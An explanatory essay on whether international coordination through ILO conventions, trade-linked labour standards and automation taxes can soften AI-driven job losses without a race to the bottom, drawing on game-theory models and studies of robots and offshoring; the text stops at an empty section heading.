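# Can international coordination cushion AI job losses without a race to the bottom in labour protection?

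## The question and the background it needs

A race to the bottom in labour protection happens when governments weaken the rules that protect workers because competing governments have done so. The worry is older than artificial intelligence. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency with 187 member states, was founded in 1919, and its constitution already describes one nation's failure to adopt humane conditions of labour as an obstacle to others that want to improve theirs. AI has revived the worry. If it replaces paid work, governments of countries short of jobs may try to keep or attract employers by making workers cheaper or easier to dismiss, and may act sooner because they expect neighbouring countries to do the same.

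Gilbert Houngbo, the ILO's Director-General, raised this prospect in the ILO's *A moment of choice* (2026). He drew on that report when he opened the organisation's annual conference in Geneva, a speech covered in Digital Watch's *ILO chief calls for human-centred AI governance at labour conference*. AI raises governance challenges "that no country can address alone", he wrote. He called international cooperation essential for managing the risks, and thought the ILO well placed to "help prevent a race to the bottom in labour standards". The passage cites two United Nations declarations in favour of cooperation and no evidence that a race has begun. A good deal has to be true before cooperation could be the cure:

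1. AI displaces workers: jobs, hours or hiring disappear because AI systems do tasks that people were paid to do.
2. Firms can move work or investment to another country, and labour protection affects where they put it.
3. Governments respond by weakening labour protection.
4. Agreements between countries can stop them.
5. Countries can share the cost of supporting the people who lose work.

Some of these claims could hold even if others are false. The third requires only that governments believe the second. A minister who thinks strict dismissal law deters foreign direct investment (investment by a company in operations it controls in another country) may relax the law even if investors hardly consider it. AI also weakens the second claim, because a company that replaces a call centre with software has no need to move it. The fifth could be worth pursuing even without a race to the bottom,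 because people who lose work need an income whatever neighbouring governments do.

### What labour protection covers, and how it weakens

Labour protection has three parts. Employment protection covers when and how an employer may dismiss people, including notice, consultation and severance pay. Collective labour rights are the rights to form unions, bargain collectively and strike. Income support means unemployment benefit, wage insurance, retraining allowances and similar payments to people who lose work.

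A country can loosen one part of labour protection while it strengthens another. In Denmark, for example, employers can dismiss workers fairly easily, but the unemployed receive generous benefits and help with retraining, and unions are strong. Most people would not describe Danish workers as poorly protected, although a score based only on dismissal rules would rank them that way. A government that shortens notice periods may therefore be trading one protection for another rather than joining a race to the bottom, and one has to look at the other two parts to tell. A government can also weaken protection without changing any statute if it stops sending inspectors and compliance, meaning what the state does in practice, collapses.

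Even an obvious cut in labour protection is not necessarily part of a race. Governments rewrite labour law after elections, in recessions, or because they think high dismissal costs discourage hiring. Such reforms have domestic causes, and governments would have made them even if no other country had changed its laws. In a race, one government's decision depends on another's. That dependence is hard to observe, since ministers can cite competitiveness as a reason for something they wanted to do anyway. Most of the evidence comes from cross-country statistics that predate modern AI.

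Regulatory chill occurs when governments keep existing protections but don't strengthen them for fear of losing business. It is even harder to see because it leaves no new law to count. It matters a great deal for AI because many protections workers might need do not exist yet, such as benefits for people who never get a first job, or a duty to consult staff before installing a system that will replace them.

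The remedy depends on which of these is happening. A promise not to lower existing standards would check a race but would not address chill, because countries would need to raise standards together to counter it. Neither agreement offers much to a government that is cutting protection for its own reasons, since concern about competitors isn't driving the cuts.

### AI displacement in late 2026

The ILO and Poland's National Research Institute estimate that about a quarter of the world's jobs are exposed to generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. According to UN News' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025), the researchers used worker surveys, expert reviews and AI models to rate nearly 30,000 job descriptions. They treated each occupation as a set of tasks, assessed how many of those tasks the technology could do, and sorted exposed occupations into four grades. In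 the lower two grades, which contain most exposed employment, AI is more likely to assist the worker. In the upper two, a larger share of the tasks is at risk of automation. Worldwide, 4.7 per cent of women's jobs and 2.4 per cent of men's are in the highest-risk grade. In high-income countries the figure for women is 9.6 per cent, largely because so many of them do clerical work.

Exposure measures technical potential. It does not show whether an employer has adopted the technology, whether doing so saves money, or whether cheaper output brings in enough new customers to keep everyone busy. The ILO acknowledges that the index leaves out the effect of putting generative AI into robots and manufacturing. Global estimates of this sort also tend to assume that an occupation involves the same tasks everywhere, which overstates what AI could change in poorer countries. The findings are dated too,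 since the statement that few jobs consist of tasks "fully automatable with current AI technology" refers to the technology of spring 2025. The figure of a quarter of jobs is a reasonable guide to where displacement could occur, but it does not predict how much will occur.

UN News reports that 34 per cent of jobs in high-income countries are exposed to AI, against 11 per cent in low-income ones. Houngbo's report describes the protection this gives poorer countries as fragile. Even there, people in the most automatable jobs tend to have computers and internet access already, while many of those whom AI could make more productive do not. Job losses can therefore arrive before productivity gains. Digital Watch's *ILO and World Bank paper says GenAI may deepen labour-market divides* reports the same conclusion from joint research by the two institutions. Outsourced office work, for example,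 has given educated young people in some countries a way into formal employment, and those countries have little money for income support if that work disappears.

The newest figures on employment itself are from the United States. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* with RAISE US, an organisation co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The report finds that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, a report for the news site Axios, add that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy gained 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the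 entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its average since 2021, while the share in the economy as a whole barely changed.

AI may explain only part of this gap. The researchers name higher interest rates and the unwinding of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. The size of the gap also depends on the assumption that white-collar work would have kept growing at its old pace. Judging the second claim in the chain requires knowing whether the missing work went to software, went to another country or is no longer done, and a count of American jobs cannot show that.

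Other evidence does not point to job losses. Irwin (2026) reports in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that the American job openings rate rose to 4.6 per cent in October 2026, its highest since May 2024, led by finance and professional services. The hiring rate, however, held steady. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) used records of how people use Anthropic's Claude models to sort 321 occupations by AI use, then compared their pay and employment from 2015 to 2025. Occupations with heavy AI use saw a 6.7 per cent decline in real wage growth after 2023, but no detectable change in employment. The decline was 10.7 per cent for the bottom quarter of earners, while there was no significant effect for top earners.

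These findings conflict less than they appear to, since the Apollo data stop in 2025 and total employment in an occupation can hold steady while fewer newcomers enter it. But they point to different protections. Notice and severance pay do not help a graduate whom nobody has hired, and unemployment benefit often requires a work record the graduate lacks. If the harm is to wages, the relevant protection is collective bargaining. Easier dismissal, the reform one would expect from a government in a race to the bottom, has little to do with either graduate hiring or wages.

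Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, a projection from the consultancy McKinsey, estimate that roughly 11 million American workers in declining occupations (with a range of 6 to 16 million) may need to change jobs over the next decade. Only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. The researchers also think the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces, so they forecast upheaval more than mass unemployment. Houngbo worries that demand for benefits may rise just as social security contributions and tax receipts come under strain, and he looks partly to international cooperation on tax for an answer. In an essay described by Irwin and Brown, Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three American presidents, argues for using the revenue from AI-driven productivity to create jobs in care, teaching and public services rather than to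 fund benefits.

### How the ILO works

The ILO is the obvious place to negotiate common standards, and unusually for an international body, it gives employers and workers votes alongside governments. Each member state sends four delegates to the International Labour Conference, two for the government, one for employers and one for workers, and each votes independently. A smaller Governing Body of 28 government, 14 employer and 14 worker members runs the organisation between conferences.

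The Conference adopts conventions, which are treaties, and recommendations, which are not binding. It had adopted 192 conventions by May 2026, according to the International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), and has since adopted Convention 193, on work through digital platforms. A state must apply a convention only if it ratifies it, which means formally accepting the treaty as binding, and it may decline to ratify indefinitely. Convention 87, on freedom of association, has 158 ratifications, according to PBS's *International Court of Justice says workers right to strike is protected*, but the United States, an ILO member, has not ratified it. The ten "fundamental" conventions, on matters such as forced labour, child labour and discrimination, are a partial exception, because all members must respect their core principles even without ratifying them.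 None of the ten is on dismissal or unemployment benefit.

A state that has ratified a convention must report to the Committee of Experts, 20 independent jurists whom the Governing Body appoints. Nunes Chaib (2017), in *Committee of Experts on the Application of Conventions and Recommendations*, describes the process. Governments report every three years on the fundamental conventions and less often on technical ones, and unions and employers' associations can also send comments. Late each year, each expert spends a week reviewing assigned files alone, and then the whole committee meets to agree on wording. If something is unclear, the committee sends the government a "direct request" for information, which stays out of its annual report. If it finds a serious or persistent failure, it publishes an "observation". A committee of the Conference, with government, employer and worker members,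 then picks about 25 of these observations for discussion, and the governments concerned must explain themselves to its members.

The ILO experts' opinions can be embarrassing, but they are not judgments. The Governing Body's resolution in the ILO's *The Request for an Advisory Opinion* (2023) quotes the experts' own description of their opinions as "non-binding". Employers cited this for years when disputing the experts' view that Convention 87 protects the right to strike. The Governing Body voted 33 to 21, with 2 abstentions, to put the question to the International Court of Justice. In May 2026, the Court answered that the convention does protect the right to strike, but it did not decide the scope of the right or the conditions for using it.

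The ILO handles complaints separately. A union or employers' association can make a "representation" that a state is not observing a convention it has ratified, and the Governing Body may publish it. A more serious procedure, under Article 26 of the ILO constitution, lets one state complain about another if both have ratified the convention at issue. Conference delegates can also file these complaints. *Complaints Under Article 26 Regarding Violations of ILO Conventions*, part of a guide by FIDH, an international federation of human rights groups, describes one that 13 worker delegates filed against Zimbabwe in 2008. The Governing Body may then appoint a Commission of Inquiry, though FIDH's *Comparing the ILO Mechanisms* notes that it generally does so only when a government has repeatedly refused to address persistent and serious violations. The government can accept the commission's recommendations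 or propose to take the matter to the International Court of Justice.

If it does neither, the ILO's only remaining power is Article 33, which lets the Governing Body propose to the Conference whatever steps it considers "wise and expedient" to make the state comply. The constitution provides for no fines, and the ILO controls no tariffs or loans that it could withhold, so other states have to impose any penalty. The Conference used the article against Myanmar in 2000, over forced labour, and asked members to make sure that their dealings with the country did not "perpetuate or extend the system of forced or compulsory labour". In 2007 Myanmar agreed to a procedure through which victims could seek redress. Western governments had their own sanctions in place by then, so it is hard to tell how much the ILO contributed to that result.

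### Standards tied to trade

They do so mainly through trade policy, which takes two forms. A labour clause is a part of a trade agreement that commits both sides, at least on paper, to labour standards, with or without penalties for a breach. A trade preference is a lower tariff that one side grants, usually a rich economy to a poorer one, and can withdraw if labour conditions are not met. Because the importing country judges whether the conditions are met, a preference is quicker to use than a clause and easier to use selectively.

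Both can use the ILO's standards without relying on its procedures. The United States has never ratified Convention 87, on freedom of association, yet its trade agreement with Mexico and Canada obliges all three countries to uphold that freedom. A state that won't ratify an ILO convention may still accept a similar obligation in return for market access.

This leverage may not reach the work that AI threatens, because tariffs apply to goods. A garment exporter can lose a great deal if an importing government withdraws a tariff preference. But the clerical and customer-service work at the top of the exposure index crosses borders as data and gets no benefit from a preference, so the government has nothing to withdraw. A labour clause with penalties can also cover services if the negotiators wrote it to do so.

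## Economic models of governments competing over labour protection

Governments that want to keep labour protection strong may need penalties, such as lost tariff preferences, or only a shared standard that each trusts the others to keep. Which they need depends on what a government can gain by weakening protection while its competitors keep theirs strong. In the example below, countries A and B compete for the same employers. The numbers show how well each government thinks its country does, counting jobs, wages and working conditions together, in arbitrary units and with A's result first.

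| | B keeps strong protection | B weakens protection |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps strong protection | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| A weakens protection | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps strong protection, A gets 4 by doing the same and 5 by weakening, because some employers move from B to A. If B weakens, A gets 1 by keeping strong protection and 2 by weakening too. Whatever B does, A gains 1 by weakening, and the same is true for B. Both therefore weaken and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had kept strong protection. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even if neither government dislikes workers or misjudges the other.

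A treaty that only records a promise does not change the payoffs in the table. A government will discount any penalty by its chance of escaping it, so for the treaty to hold, the penalty multiplied by the chance of enforcement must exceed the 1 that a government gains by weakening protection. Better inspection therefore allows much smaller penalties. If the chance of enforcement is 10 per cent, the penalty must be above 10, which is twice the best payoff in the table. If the chance is 50 per cent, the penalty only has to be above 2.

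The outcome can change if a country that weakens its protection alone gets 3 instead of 5, perhaps because investors care more about skills and roads than about dismissal law. A now prefers to keep strong protection if B does, since 4 is more than 3, but still prefers to weaken if B weakens, since 2 is more than 1. This is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each settle for a hare. Both countries may end up with strong protection or both with weak protection, depending on what each expects the other to do. If A thinks B is equally likely to keep or weaken its protection, both of A's choices are worth 2.5 on average. If A thinks B is more likely to keep its protection than to weaken it, A does better by keeping its own.

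In a stag hunt, each government wants to keep the labour standard as long as the others do, so it matters little that the ILO cannot fine violators. A convention is enough because it sets the standard, ratification shows that a government intends to comply, and published reports let other governments check. In a prisoner's dilemma, a government can ratify, take the credit and then weaken its rules or stop enforcing them, so the agreement also needs a way to punish violations. Trade penalties can do this if the importing country is willing to impose them at some cost to its own buyers.

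### Which game governments are playing

Legal scholars disagree about whether governments competing over labour standards face a prisoner's dilemma, a dispute Menashe (2020) describes in *The Race to the Bottom Revisited*. Alan Hyde argued that countries gain little trade and investment by ignoring certain basic standards, and only briefly, so cooperation on those standards is a stag hunt. He accepted that countries are tempted to ignore other standards. Guy Davidov replied that a developing country competing with a rich one can often attract investment only by offering cheaper labour, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma again.

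Menashe thinks that choosing between the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma does little to solve the problem, because both require trust. The article borrows the game theorist Robert Aumann's idea of a "correlating device", a public signal that players use to decide what to do, as drivers use a traffic light. ILO standards could be such a signal. But a signal works only if each player does best by obeying it when the others obey. That is true in the stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma played once, where A gets 5 rather than 4 by weakening protection even when it is certain that B will comply. The distinction therefore matters more than Menashe allows. Menashe (2026), in *How International Labor Law Is Actually Enforced and Why It Matters*, comes closer to recognising this, arguing that states still have strong incentives to defect after agreeing to cooperate, so cooperation needs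 reliable monitoring and enforcement.

Repetition can also help. Countries that trade with each other meet year after year, and Menashe points out that the agreement establishing the World Trade Organization has no end date. Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma every year, and each keeps strong protection until the other weakens its own, then weakens permanently. A government that weakens first gains 1 that year and loses 2 in every later year. It has no incentive to weaken as long as it values next year's results at least a third as much as this year's. Ministers facing an election may value them less than that. Patience is also not enough, since Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary paper on coordination failures, notes that others must detect and punish a breach well enough.

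A country that retaliates against its neighbour's weak labour law by weakening its own harms its own workers. Menashe considers such retaliation implausible because labour rights have value in themselves. If governments won't retaliate in kind, they need another threat to sustain cooperation, most obviously one involving trade.

Evolutionary game theory does not assume that governments calculate all this in advance. In its models, governments try policies and keep those that seem to work, and occasionally one departs from the pattern for its own reasons. A few departures at once can tip the whole group from cooperation into defection, even though every country would prefer to keep good standards. In the stag hunt above, among many countries of equal weight, weakening protection becomes the better policy once fewer than half keep it strong. In Menashe's version, where joint cooperation yields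 3, defection always yields 2 and a lone cooperator gets nothing, cooperation survives only while more than two-thirds take part.

Countries also differ in power, which Menashe models with the hawk-dove game. Two peaceful players get 2 each, an aggressive player takes 3 from a peaceful one, who gets nothing, and two aggressive players lose 1 each. When one side is plainly stronger, it learns to be aggressive and the weaker side learns to give way. Rich countries can secure market access and standards that suit them this way, and repeating the game does not help, because the stronger side is content with the outcome. In 1957, the drafters of the treaty that created the European Economic Community left most social policy to national governments, expecting trade itself to level standards up. Menashe doubts that this would work among countries as unequal as today's, and favours international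 standards that vary with a country's level of development. Menashe would give a special place to freedom of association and collective bargaining, since workers who can organise can negotiate further rights and help enforce existing ones.

### Competing for investors

The payoffs in these games are assumed. Economists have tried to derive them from how firms behave, and the results give less support to the idea of a race to the bottom than the simple payoff table does.

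A race to the bottom can happen only if a cut in labour protection in one country makes other governments want to cut theirs. Economists call such policies strategic complements. Davies and Vadlamannati (2011), in *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?*, tested for this in data on developing countries. They think a mistaken belief about investors could be enough to start a race. Their 2013 model explains why collective labour rights might be complements. In the model, each government decides how much bargaining power its unions have against multinational companies. More power raises wages at every firm that comes, but leads some firms to choose a rival country instead. With more firms, the rival can then give its own unions more power. Likewise, when one government weakens bargaining rights, it draws firms away from the rival, which then has reason to weaken its own.

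When countries' protection levels are complements, cuts can level off before protection reaches zero. Suppose each of two countries responds to any cut by the other with a cut half as large. If A cuts by 10 points for reasons of its own, B cuts by 5, A by a further 2.5, and so on, until A is about 13 points below where it began and B about 7. The same process would magnify an increase in protection, so it could also produce a race to the top.

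Knowing how strongly governments react to each other does not tell us whether globalisation pushes them in either direction. Im and McLaren (2021), in *Foreign Direct Investment, Global Value Chains, and Labor Rights*, built a model to find out. Firms from a rich "North" make goods by carrying out many tasks, some at home and some in one of several "Southern" countries. Events run in this order:

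1. Each Southern government sets bargaining rights, which fix the share of a firm's surplus that goes to its workers.
2. Firms decide whether to enter the industry.
3. Each firm learns how well each country suits it, chooses one, and pays a set-up cost it cannot recover.
4. Workers and the firm divide the surplus, and production begins.

When a government raises the workers' share, workers get more from every firm that stays. But some firms go to other countries, which is the effect critics of globalisation emphasise. Some other firms are discouraged from entering the industry, which leaves consumers everywhere with fewer products.

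Globalisation can then happen in two ways, with very different results. If moving tasks abroad becomes cheaper, firms shift more work to the South. Competition passes the savings on to consumers through lower prices, so the money that workers and firms divide stays the same but buys more. A government's gain from a larger share and its loss if firms leave therefore rise in the same proportion, and bargaining rights do not change.

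Workers' rights weaken as more countries become possible hosts for multinational firms, and fall towards zero when there are very many similar hosts. This is because each country has fewer firms from which workers can gain, but raising workers' share of the surplus still drives away just as many. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 1,000 firms split equally among the hosts, and that raising workers' share by one percentage point drives one firm out of a country, however many hosts there are. With 100 hosts, each has ten firms. The extra point gains workers a tenth of one firm's surplus, but they lose the share they were receiving from the firm that leaves, so the increase is worthwhile only if their share is below 10 per cent. With 500 hosts, each has two firms and the limit is 2 per cent. This example leaves out the smaller effects on prices and on entry into the industry.

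Im and McLaren say their model may be biased towards finding a race to the bottom, since strong labour rights can only deter investors in it. Real firms may value skilled workers or a good reputation. The model also oddly implies that a closed economy would have no reason to grant bargaining rights, because their only purpose in the model is to move income from foreign companies to local workers. The paper's statistical tests found little effect in either direction, though they may be of limited value here.

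### Passing the cost to foreigners

An open economy can have a reason to raise labour protection when foreigners pay for part of it. In a 2006 model by Nancy Chau and Ravi Kanbur, summarised by Im and McLaren, developing countries compete to export to a rich one. When a large exporter tightens its labour standards, its costs rise and so does the world price of the product, so foreign buyers bear some of the expense. A small exporter cannot move the price, so its own producers bear nearly all of it. Large countries therefore have more reason to set strict standards. Whether other exporters then tighten or relax their own rules depends on the shape of the demand curve in the importing country. If exporters respond to weaker standards elsewhere by tightening their own, no race to the bottom can start.

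Income support may behave in a similar way. *Endogenous Labor Market Institutions in an Open Economy* (Felbermayr, Larch and Lechthaler, 2012) models two trading countries that each set unemployment benefits in their own interest. Generous benefits raise the lowest wage people will accept, which raises export prices, so foreigners bear part of the cost. The more open economy chooses more generous benefits. The smaller economy does too, because its trading partners bear more of the cost. This is the reverse of Chau and Kanbur's result on size, probably because the countries sell different kinds of products. A small exporter of an ordinary product has no power over its price, but firms with distinctive products have some, even in a small country.

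Felbermayr and colleagues also find that a country's best level of benefits does not depend on the level its partner chooses. If so, a government that cuts benefits because its neighbour has done so is making a mistake. Their model also suggests that governments acting alone allow too much unemployment, so it provides little support for an international minimum on benefits. It better supports the claim that openness and generous income support can coexist.

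A second model by Im and McLaren (2023), in *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards*, covers safety and other working conditions and shows when this advantage disappears. It considers only improvements that reduce output, not ones such as better lighting that may pay for themselves. In a closed economy, an improvement that raises the labour needed for each task by 1 per cent lowers wages by 1 per cent. Once the country trades with countries whose workers have different strengths, foreigners bear part of the loss. If the elasticity of substitution between countries' workers is 2, meaning that they can replace each other moderately well, the same improvement lowers wages by 0.75 per cent with two countries and 0.55 per cent with ten. Standards rise as more countries join, partly because foreigners bear more of the loss and partly because people on higher incomes want better conditions.

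The result changes when the new countries have workers with nearly the same skills. Buyers can then replace one country's workers with another's, so a government that raises standards can no longer pass on much of the cost. As more such countries compete, standards fall back towards the level a closed economy would choose, but not below it. Im and McLaren suggest that both effects applied to Mexico, where trade with the United States should have improved standards and China's arrival as a competitor should have weakened them.

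In both models, labour protection falls when many countries sell the same kind of labour, but the models differ on how far. Bargaining rights fall towards zero because their only purpose in the model is to take a share from foreign firms. Working conditions fall less far because workers still place some value on them even when no foreigner pays for them.

### What AI changes

None of these models includes AI, so we can only infer how they apply to it. AI could let companies move more tasks abroad. If it only lowers the cost of sending work to countries that already do it, Im and McLaren's result on cheaper offshoring suggests that bargaining rights need not suffer. But translation software could let a customer-service company use workers in dozens of countries whose languages used to exclude them. That would increase the number of similar host countries, which is what drives rights down.

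Im and McLaren also assume that workers not hired by a multinational can find ordinary work at the ordinary wage. If AI makes such work scarce, losing an employer hurts a country far more than in their model, and governments are more tempted to weaken protection. In the prisoner's dilemma above, if the gain from weakening rose from 1 to 2, the penalty would have to exceed 20 to deter a government facing a 10 per cent chance of enforcement.

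But cheaper software also weakens the incentive to cut labour protection, because labour becomes a smaller share of firms' costs. Suppose protection adds 10 per cent to the cost of employing someone. If labour makes up 60 per cent of a firm's costs, removing that protection cuts its total costs by about 5 per cent. If labour makes up only 10 per cent, the saving is about 1 per cent, which is much less likely to determine where the firm puts an office. With less to gain from undercutting each other, governments could move from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, in which each prefers to keep protection if the others do.

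Workers may lose bargaining power even if their rights stay the same. In the bargaining models, a company that has paid to set up in a country earns nothing there without local workers. If it can switch to software, it can still earn something without them, so the surplus that the law divides is smaller, and even strong rights give workers only a fixed share of it.

Weaker protection also will not necessarily save the job. If a worker costs 100 and software that does the same task costs 95, cutting labour costs to 90 may keep the worker employed. If the software costs 30, the same cut only leaves the worker with less protection until the software arrives. A cut that does save a job from software takes nothing directly from a neighbouring country, so it is a domestic choice between protection and employment, and international penalties are poorly suited to it. Governments still compete with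 each other if they also hope to attract employers from abroad, or think they can.

### The automation trap and a tax in one country

Firms might automate too much even if no government weakened labour protection. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, start from the fact that workers are also customers. A firm that replaces an employee with software keeps the whole saving in wages. The former employee then spends less, and the lost sales are spread across every firm in the market.

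The model has *N* identical firms, each deciding what fraction of its tasks to automate. A task costs *w* in wages or *c* with AI, so automating it saves *s* = *w* − *c*. Displaced workers recover a fraction *η* of their lost income through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend a fraction *λ* of their income on what these firms sell. Each automated task therefore removes *ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w* from the firms' combined sales. The parameter *k* measures how quickly automation gets harder as a firm moves on to less suitable tasks.

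A firm acting alone counts only its own share of the lost sales, *ℓ*/*N*, and automates a fraction (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its tasks. If all the firms chose together to maximise their joint profit, they would count the whole loss and automate (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. Each firm acting alone therefore automates an extra *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k* of its tasks. This excess grows with the number of competitors and is zero for a monopoly, which bears the entire loss itself.

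The paper's illustrative values include seven firms, a wage of 1, an AI cost of 0.30, half of workers' income spent in the sector and 30 per cent of lost income replaced. With *k* set at 1, each firm automates 65 per cent of its tasks, although 35 per cent would be best for all of them. Compared with no automation, automating 35 per cent would raise profit by about 0.061 per task, while automating 65 per cent raises it by only 0.016, so competition destroys roughly three-quarters of the gain. Workers' income falls to about 55 per cent of its original level instead of 76 per cent. Every firm can foresee this and still profits by automating more than the others would like, so the firms face the same prisoner's dilemma as the governments.

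Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas then test possible remedies. A universal basic income adds the same amount to spending however much firms automate, so it does not change their choices. A tax on profits takes the same proportion whatever the firm does, so the most profitable rate of automation stays the same. Voluntary agreements between firms fail because each firm would gain by breaking them. Retraining, wage insurance and giving workers a share of profits all reduce the excess automation but do not normally eliminate it. Only a tax on each automated task eliminates it, and the tax must equal the part of the lost sales that falls on other firms. With the figures above, the tax is 0.30 per task, or 30 per cent of the wage.

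Severance pay also reduces excess automation in the model, because it makes replacing a worker more expensive and gives the worker money to spend. Adding severance worth a fifth of the wage per task to the same example would shrink the gap between how much firms automate and how much would be best for them jointly from 30 percentage points to about 21. A government that cut severance to attract employers would therefore encourage the over-automation that is hurting them. Lower wages slow automation but stop it only when they come close to the cost of AI, and the paper notes that workers would then face poverty instead of displacement.

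The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the sector. In an extension where they spend some there, the excess automation shrinks but remains. If owners spent half their profits in the sector, the same share that workers spend of their income, each firm in the example would automate about 61 per cent of its tasks instead of 65, and 35 per cent would still be best for all the firms. The authors also measure income in money, so the calculation leaves out part of the benefit of cheaper goods. They describe the result as a vulnerability rather than a crisis already under way, and displacement is not yet large enough for falling profits to reveal it.

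The model has one closed economy and no foreign governments. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas remark that if only one country taxes automation, the tax could push automation offshore, and that this strengthens the case for coordination or for border charges like those in carbon policy. They do not model this, but one of their results allows an inference about it. When only some firms agree to act together, they take account only of the sales they themselves lose. A government that taxes automation for the benefit of its own firms is in much the same position. With two equal countries sharing a market and many firms in each, it would choose a tax of 0.175 when the right one for both is 0.35. With ten equal countries, it would choose a tenth of the right rate. A modest tax could therefore be worth having even if no other country had one, provided that firms did not move abroad.

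An automation tax in one country may not protect jobs there if firms can move the automated task abroad. At a tax of 0.175, AI costs 0.475 per task at home and 0.30 abroad, so a firm gains by moving the task if the move costs less than the tax. For software, moving could mean little more than buying the service from a foreign supplier. The worker at home still loses the job, and the treasury collects nothing. Each government would then prefer the others to tax while it did not. Preventing this requires enforceable commitments, perhaps to a common minimum rate like the one many countries have accepted for corporate profits. A border charge would be hard to collect, because Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect tax authorities to measure automation from payroll records and procurement audits, which no authority can easily demand from a company in another country.

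Severance pay is harder to escape in this way. The employer owes it for dismissing a worker in its home country, regardless of where the software that replaced them runs. But a firm can avoid future severance by hiring fewer people.

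## Studies of firms: does automation move work between countries, and do dismissal rules affect it?

If automation in rich countries takes work away from poorer ones, governments in the poorer countries have a new reason to make their workers cheaper to employ. Whether weaker employment protection would help those countries depends on how firms weigh dismissal costs when they decide what to automate. Economists have studied in detail how industrial robots move work between countries, and more recently how generative AI does.

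### American robots and Latin American jobs

Many Mexican factories assemble goods for American companies, so Mexico is a good place to study whether automation moves work between countries. Faber (2020), in *Robots and Reshoring*, compared local labour markets there between 1990 and 2015. Nobody records which American robot replaced which Mexican worker, so Faber estimated how exposed each area was. Exposure was high where many people worked in export factories in 1990, in industries that relied on Mexican imports and where American firms later installed many robots. Rising wages or other changes in Mexico might also have led American firms to buy robots. To rule this out, Faber predicted American robot numbers from robot adoption in other countries.

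In an area with average exposure, the share of people in work grew by 0.43 percentage points less over the period than it would have without American robots. Nationally, that is about 270,000 jobs. Machine operators with little education lost the most. Exports and the number of export factories fell by similar proportions, which suggests that the jobs were lost because trade fell. Faber points out that American companies need not have brought any production home, since sending less new work to Mexico would have had the same effect. The national total assumes that American robots did not affect employment in unexposed areas, because the method measures only differences between areas.

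In *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?*, Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler (2019) also find that American robots reduced Mexico's exports, but they find no overall loss of jobs. They used tax authority records of each municipality's exports from 2004 to 2014. One more robot per thousand American workers, about twice the actual increase in that decade, lowered the growth of exports to the United States per worker by 6.7 per cent. Manufacturing employment fell in areas where machines could easily do the existing jobs, but it rose elsewhere. Total wage employment did not change even in the vulnerable areas, perhaps because displaced factory workers found jobs in services.

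The two studies differ partly in method. Faber measures exposure by what each area made before robots arrived, whereas Artuc and colleagues use the export pattern of 2004, which robots may already have altered. Artuc and colleagues objected that an early version of Faber's study estimated local exports by dividing national exports among areas with a formula, instead of using local trade records. Ripani's *The Future of Work in Latin America and the Caribbean*, published by the Inter-American Development Bank, even reports that American robots increased employment in Mexico while reducing it in Colombia and Brazil. The loss of Mexican exports is therefore better established than the loss of Mexican jobs.

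Colombia offers a cleaner test because it had only 124 robots in 2016, so domestic automation can hardly explain changes in employment there. Kugler, Kugler and colleagues (2020), in *U.S. Robots and their Impacts in the Tropics*, matched social security records to American robot adoption by industry from 2011 to 2016. Colombia lost between about 0.9 and 1.4 formal jobs for each additional American robot. American firms added 70,000 robots, which implies a total loss of 63,000 to 100,000 jobs. Dismissals rose and hiring fell in the exposed industries, and the effects were greatest in places that had exported most to the United States.

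A later version of this research, *US Robots and their Impacts in Developing Countries* (Kugler, Kugler and Rodrigo, 2025), found milder effects. It followed 2.9 million people who had jobs in 2009 until 2016. Workers in a highly exposed industry earned about 1.4 per cent less over those years than workers in a barely exposed one, but did not spend significantly fewer years in employment. They also changed jobs less often. The earlier and later findings could both be true, since a study that follows people already in work will miss young people whom nobody hired. However, the fall in exports was mainly in the primary sector (such as farming and mining), which does not fit well with the idea that factory robots are bringing assembly work back to the United States.

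### Why robots can also increase trade

When a robot makes an American factory cheaper to run, the factory can make some things that it used to import. But it also sells more, so it needs more parts, some of which come from abroad. *Robots, Tasks and Trade* (Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers, 2018) estimates the net effect using two decades of data on robots and trade by country and industry. When the number of robots per worker in a rich country's industry rose by 10 per cent, its imports from poorer countries in the same industry rose by 6.1 per cent, mostly because it bought more parts and components. Its exports to those countries rose by 11.8 per cent.

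Poorer countries thus sold more to the automating industry and also faced more competition from it. In simulations, Artuc and colleagues find that wages in poorer countries may rise as a result. Faber notes that when Artuc and colleagues looked at the United States alone, greater use of robots did not increase imports from developing countries. That result is closer to those of the Mexican and Colombian studies, which all concern American robots. A country that supplies parts to European factories may have gained from the same technology that led to plant closures in Mexican towns.

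Artuc and colleagues, in their study of Mexico, cite surveys in which only about 4 per cent of manufacturers in several European countries had moved some production back home between 2010 and 2012, while many more were still sending work abroad. Robots may have had more effect on work that had not yet moved abroad. Kugler and colleagues cite research on 3,313 manufacturers in seven European countries, which found that firms using robots were less likely to move production outside Europe.

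### Generative AI and offshored services

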